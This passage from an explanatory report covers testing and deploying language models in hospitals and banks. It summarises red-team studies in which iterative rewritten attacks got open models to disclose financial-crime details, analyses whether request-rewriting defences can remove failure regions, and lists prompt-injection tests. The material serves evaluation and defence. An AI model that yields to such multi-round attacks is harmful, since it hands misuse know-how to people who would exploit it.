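Dimino and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When a request failed, another language model used the judges' feedback to rewrite it and try again, up to a total of five rounds. These are the results for five of the models:

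| Model | Attacks that succeeded, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Attacks that succeeded by round 5 | Score, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | −0.211 | 95.9% | −0.266 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.4% | −0.248 | 80.1% | −0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | −0.324 | 98.9% | −0.341 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | −0.309 | 99.5% | −0.338 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | −0.339 | 98.6% | −0.363 |

Ranking the models by score instead of attack success rate changes some of the order. By round five, attacks had succeeded more often on Nemotron-3-Nano than on Qwen3-30B, but Nemotron-3-Nano had a slightly better score. Attacks succeeded most often on Qwen3-32B, but Olmo had the worst score. The score is most useful at this stage, when nearly every attack has succeeded and the success rates are almost equal. But some of the score differences are tiny, and a better score can mean either that a model's disclosures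 were milder or that it offered more safe alternatives.

The averages do not clearly support Dimino and colleagues' conclusion that longer exchanges made the disclosures more severe as well as more common. For all nine models, the attack success rate grew by a larger proportion than the penalty did. For Nemotron-3-Nano, successful attacks rose by 80% while the penalty rose by 26%. This comparison is rough, because the score also depends on safe alternatives and on disagreement between judges. Separate counts of low-, medium- and high-severity disclosures would show whether severity increased.

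Good answers can also cancel out bad ones in the score. A model that gives a highly severe disclosure half the time and a safe alternative the other half averages 0, the same as a model that always refuses. A bank would not consider these two models equally risky, so it should add up the harm from disclosures separately.

The success rates measure how often the tests found failures, not how often failures would occur in ordinary use. The researchers first instructed each model to explain financial crimes in technical detail and without moral judgement, which no bank would tell its own chatbot to do. The tests also left out the strongest models, although Dimino and colleagues point out that financial firms often choose smaller ones for cost and control.

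### Advice to the public and what it costs

Ordinary customers are more likely to receive an incomplete answer. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports a test by Saturn, a UK company that supplies AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, on topics such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average, and 88% of the time on hard questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time.

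An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, some of which may have done little harm. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers, and out-of-date rules for about 1.3% of all answers. These errors are rarer than the overall failure rate implies, but someone who relies on them could lose money. Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots, which is another reason to treat the results with caution. The consumer organisation Which? also found many inaccuracies when it put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025.

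Neither test shows how much money people lose. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that 16% of consumers use AI to help with their finances, mostly to summarise, explain or compare information. That figure shows how many are exposed to errors, but not how many act on them. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, which sells professional services, and relied on self-reported losses. People may blame a chatbot for an investment that fell for other reasons, or may not know that they missed a tax allowance.

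Medicine has better evidence, such as the reviews of real consultations in the Kenyan clinics. A bank could do something similar by having advisers review a random sample of conversations and then, if the customers consent, checking what those customers did with their money. It could measure many losses in pounds or dollars, although the same loss would hurt a poor household more than a rich one. Other losses, such as those from bad advice about pension contributions, might not appear for decades.

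## How a map of failures changes a deployment

Once a hospital or bank has ranked its failure regions, it must decide how to handle each one. It can stop using the model for those requests, send them to a person, add a check or a data source, retrain the model, or accept the risk and record the reason. The choice depends partly on how well the software can recognise requests that fall in the region.

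### What each choice costs when the software is wrong

| Choice | How the software recognises the region | Cost of a missed match | Cost of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the use | A rule or classifier, before the model answers | The user gets an answer the hospital meant to block | The user gets no help with a safe question |
| Send to a person | A rule or classifier, before or after the model answers | The model's answer goes out without review | An expert spends time on a safe question |
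| Add a check or data source | A rule or classifier, or nothing if it runs on every request | The answer goes out unchecked | An unnecessary lookup or warning |
| Retrain | Nothing at run time, but testers need a description to choose training questions | Failures outside the training set may remain | Training may spoil answers that were right |
| Accept the risk | Nothing before answering, but reviewers need a way to find the requests later | Harm goes uncounted | Reviewers misjudge the failure rate |

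Suppose the hospital sends questions about children with kidney disease to a pharmacist. Of 10,000 requests a month, 500 are in this region. If the software recognises 90% of them and wrongly places 5% of the other requests in the region, the pharmacist receives 450 questions from the region and 475 from outside it. The assistant still answers the 50 questions that the software misses, and gets about 20 wrong. If the pharmacist makes no mistakes, the expected harm per request falls from 1.166 units to about 0.26. If the pharmacist gets 5% of the questions wrong, it falls to about 0.38.

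Checking the latest kidney test in each child's record would probably reduce the matching errors. Some children will have no recent test. Treating a missing result as a match is safer but gives the pharmacist more work.

Excluding the region avoids that work and may be the only option at night, when no pharmacist is on duty. But the same matching errors would leave 475 safe questions a month unanswered. Some nurses might then use a public chatbot that the hospital has never tested.

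A check can run on every request, so there is no need to recognise which requests fall in the failing region. For example, a program could recalculate each dose from the child's weight and kidney function and hold back any answer that differs. It would catch wrong doses but not missing warnings. Giving the assistant a data source helps when the failure comes from missing information, as when a nurse's question leaves out the child's kidney disease. An out-of-date test result could still mislead the assistant.

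The hospital can reasonably accept the risk for routine adult questions, which contribute only 0.016 units of expected harm. It should record the share of use, failure rate and severity it assumed, so that staff can revisit the decision if any of them changes.

### Retraining on known failures

With retraining, the software doesn't have to recognise the region at run time. Huang and colleagues retrained two models using failures that PROBELLM had found. They mixed questions that each model had answered wrongly with others it had answered correctly, so that it would not get worse at questions it could already answer. During training, the model answered each question eight times, and each answer that GPT-5.2 judged correct earned a reward.

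Scores on a set of failure-prone questions improved as the training set grew to about 150–200 examples, then fell slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger training sets contained too many similar failures, which taught the models narrow patterns. Scores on other questions from the original benchmarks stayed stable.

The experiment shows that a small number of examples can help, but not how much of each failure region the training repaired. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they kept the failure-prone test questions apart from the training questions. Even if they did, near-copies written by PROBELLM's local search could have ended up in both sets. They also chose test questions that the original model had mostly failed, and a model may pass some of those on a second run by luck.

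The training method, GRPO, compares the model's eight answers to each question, so the model learns almost nothing from a question it gets wrong all eight times. If an assistant has never learned how a drug behaves in damaged kidneys, giving it a reliable reference to consult will probably help more than this kind of training.

### Testing a repair on new questions

A repair can also change which failure is most common. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) trained a search program to find input changes that made a model fail. A person chose which failures to fix, and the researchers then retrained the model. The summarisation model BART at first failed most often when the program deleted a random word. After retraining, it failed most often when the program repeated one.

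They saw a similar shift in the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the prompts they were trying to fix, the ratio of men to women in the images fell from 1.65 to 1.16. But the worst prompts, which had been about an artist in a research centre, were now about a scientist in a corporate office.

When a repair makes the most common failure rarer, the second most common can become the new worst case even if its own rate has not changed. In one of the study's image classifiers, the new peaks were lower than the original ones. A new worst case therefore does not prove that the repair made something else worse. To find out, testers need to compare failure rates for the neighbouring inputs before and after the repair.

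Testing the retrained dosing assistant means writing new questions about children with kidney disease and about similar patients, such as children with healthy kidneys and adults with kidney disease. Suppose retraining corrects 95% of the known failing inputs, but the failure rate on new questions about children with kidney disease falls only from 40% to 25%. Suppose the assistant also starts giving smaller doses to children in general, which raises its failure rate on other children's doses from 10% to 20%. The expected harm per request then falls by 19%, from 1.166 units to 0.941. A tester who looked only at the known failing inputs would have expected a drop of about 81%.

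The financial agent that Galeone and colleagues tested likewise improved much more on the questions used to develop the changes than on others.

### Can rewriting requests remove a region?

Some developers rewrite each request into a safer form before it reaches the model, instead of changing the model itself. Munshi and colleagues argue that this cannot remove a failure region if the rewriting is continuous, meaning that similar requests remain similar after rewriting. They also assume that the harm score changes gradually from one request to the next and that the rewriter leaves every safe request unchanged.

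Consider a harmful request that is close to a safe one. The rewriter cannot move the safe request, so it can move the harmful one only a limited distance. The harm score can fall only so far over that distance. If it started well above the cutoff, it will still be above the cutoff afterwards. Munshi and colleagues conclude that a region survives if

margin > ℓ × (K + 1)

The margin is the gap between the cutoff of 0.5 and the lowest score in the region. K is the most the rewriter can stretch the distance between two requests, and ℓ is how quickly the harm score changes along the path from the original request to the rewritten one.

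Their measurements don't show that this condition holds. On the old model Llama 3 8B, they estimated a margin of 0.375 and values of K between 13 and 23, depending on the defence. For one of the three defences, the region is certain to survive only if ℓ is below about 0.03, and the limit is lower for the other two. They don't report ℓ. Their estimate of how quickly the score can change anywhere is 6.75, more than 200 times the 0.03 limit, although ℓ could be much smaller than 6.75.

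They do report that a related formula held without exception:

score after rewriting ≥ 0.5 − 6.75 × K × distance to the nearest safe request

With these values of K, the right-hand side is negative for any distance above about 0.006. Scores cannot be negative, so the formula was almost certain to hold.

The experiment itself is better evidence. Munshi and colleagues repeated their grid search with each of three defences in place.

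| Defence | Failing cells that still failed | Share of the grid reached | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0% | 1.00 |
| Filter for unusual text | 76.5% | 52.6% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 70.0% | 50.9% | 1.00 |
| Rewriting based on written principles | 27.3% | 18.7% | 1.00 |

None of the defences prevented the most harmful answers. The last defence seems to have removed most of the failing cells, but the search reached far fewer cells with it in place. Of the roughly 270 cells that no longer failed, at most about ten contained a tested request that scored as safe. The others were empty, so the results don't show whether they are safe.

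The argument doesn't apply to blocking a request or sending it to a person, because neither is continuous. A rule can send one of two almost identical questions to a pharmacist and leave the other to the assistant. Munshi and colleagues write that substantially shrinking the failure regions requires a discontinuous defence that makes the system less useful. The loss of usefulness may be small if the rule rarely matches requests it shouldn't. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also doesn't cover checks on the model's answers, random changes to requests or conversations with several turns.

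The assumption of gradual change is doubtful for medicine too. Changing "mg" to "mcg" barely alters a sentence but changes the dose a thousandfold.

### A test framework for regulated software

Whichever option a hospital chooses, it needs a routine for testing the result. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes one that matches six categories of risk to types of test.

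| Risk | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with answers from experts; checks that the software found the right documents |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant should refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | Attempts to extract invented patient details; documents with hidden instructions |
| Bias | Pairs of questions that differ only in a personal detail |
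| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, rerun on each new version |
| Deliberate misuse | Attacks by testers, who turn each successful one into a permanent test |

Developers run these tests before release and use the reports to block any version that does not meet the organisation's limits. Zhou recommends the most thorough testing where mistakes would have the worst consequences. For risky uses, a hospital can also run the assistant alongside its normal work without letting anyone act on the answers.

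The fixed set, which programmers call a regression suite, combines important everyday tasks with failures that testers have already found. Like Payzun and colleagues, Zhou would retest whenever the model, prompts or document search changes, and also after a major update to the documents.

Zhou sets no limits for passing the tests. Requiring zero failures works badly for language models, because if a suite has 100 questions and the assistant gets each one wrong on 1% of runs, at least one will fail 63% of the time even when nothing has changed. A small suite can also miss a real increase in failures. A hospital would need roughly 430 independent questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a region's failure rate from 5% to 10%.

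Some of the proposed checks are weak. Zhou suggests searching automatically for refusal phrases and forbidden keywords, but Wan and colleagues showed that rules based on refusal phrases misjudge some answers. Zhou also suggests that minor prompt changes may require running only part of the suite, but Wu and colleagues found that adding one prompt to encourage complete recommendations made specialised clinical products worse.

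The framework is a sensible checklist that draws on Zhou's experience with a help assistant for clinical research software. One example failure is mixing old and current procedures. Zhou reports no failure rates from that work and acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations. There is no evidence yet that the checklist reduces harm.

### Retesting after updates

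A new model can remove some failure regions and introduce others, so rerunning old tests is not enough. Huang and colleagues ran PROBELLM on several generations of OpenAI and Mistral models. The number of failure clusters fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to five for GPT-5.2. Among the four Mistral models, the average error rate fell from 81% for the oldest to 57% for the newest, but both had 16 clusters. The searches adapted to each model, so the models did not answer the same questions.

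One of GPT-5.2's failure clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. A test suite built from an older model's failures might contain nothing on it. After a major update, a hospital should therefore test the known failure regions with new questions and also run a fresh search. If it relied on an earlier test that found no failures, it needs to repeat that test, because the result applies only to the version tested.

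An update may also make a restriction unnecessary. While pharmacists answer the questions about children with kidney disease, the hospital can run the new model on the same questions without showing anyone its answers. If the model failed on 40% of them, the hospital could estimate that rate to within about 4.5 percentage points by comparing 450 of its answers with the pharmacists'. If the rate turned out to be very low, the hospital could consider letting the assistant answer these questions again.

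### Monitoring live use

Zhou recommends tracking user feedback, refusal rates and the mix of questions after release, and rerunning selected tests on the live system. These signals are easy to collect, but none of them directly measures how often real answers are wrong. A rise in questions about newborns, for example, shows only that the hospital's earlier estimate of expected harm may be out of date.

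Reviewers also need to look for requests that the software failed to match. In the earlier example, the assistant answers 9,075 requests a month on its own, including 50 about children with kidney disease. A random sample of 200 answers would include about one of those 50. The hospital would find more by searching patient records at the end of the month for children with kidney disease and reviewing every answer the assistant gave about them.

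### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some clinical software. Zhou writes that FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, like other guidance on AI in health, stresses robustness, transparency, control of bias and continued monitoring. In Zhou's view, such guidance describes what developers must demonstrate but not how to test a language model inside a product.

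Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using measures and thresholds they have set in advance. The Act does not specify the thresholds.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, which already have to meet EU product safety law.

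Bhattacharyya and colleagues designed their tests for language models around US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI must still meet the general expectations for managing risk at banks.

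State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September.

On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

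The OCC's framework is for examiners and does not set supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A national bank therefore still has to decide how many serious failures it will tolerate from a customer chatbot and how much testing it needs to show that the chatbot stays below that limit.
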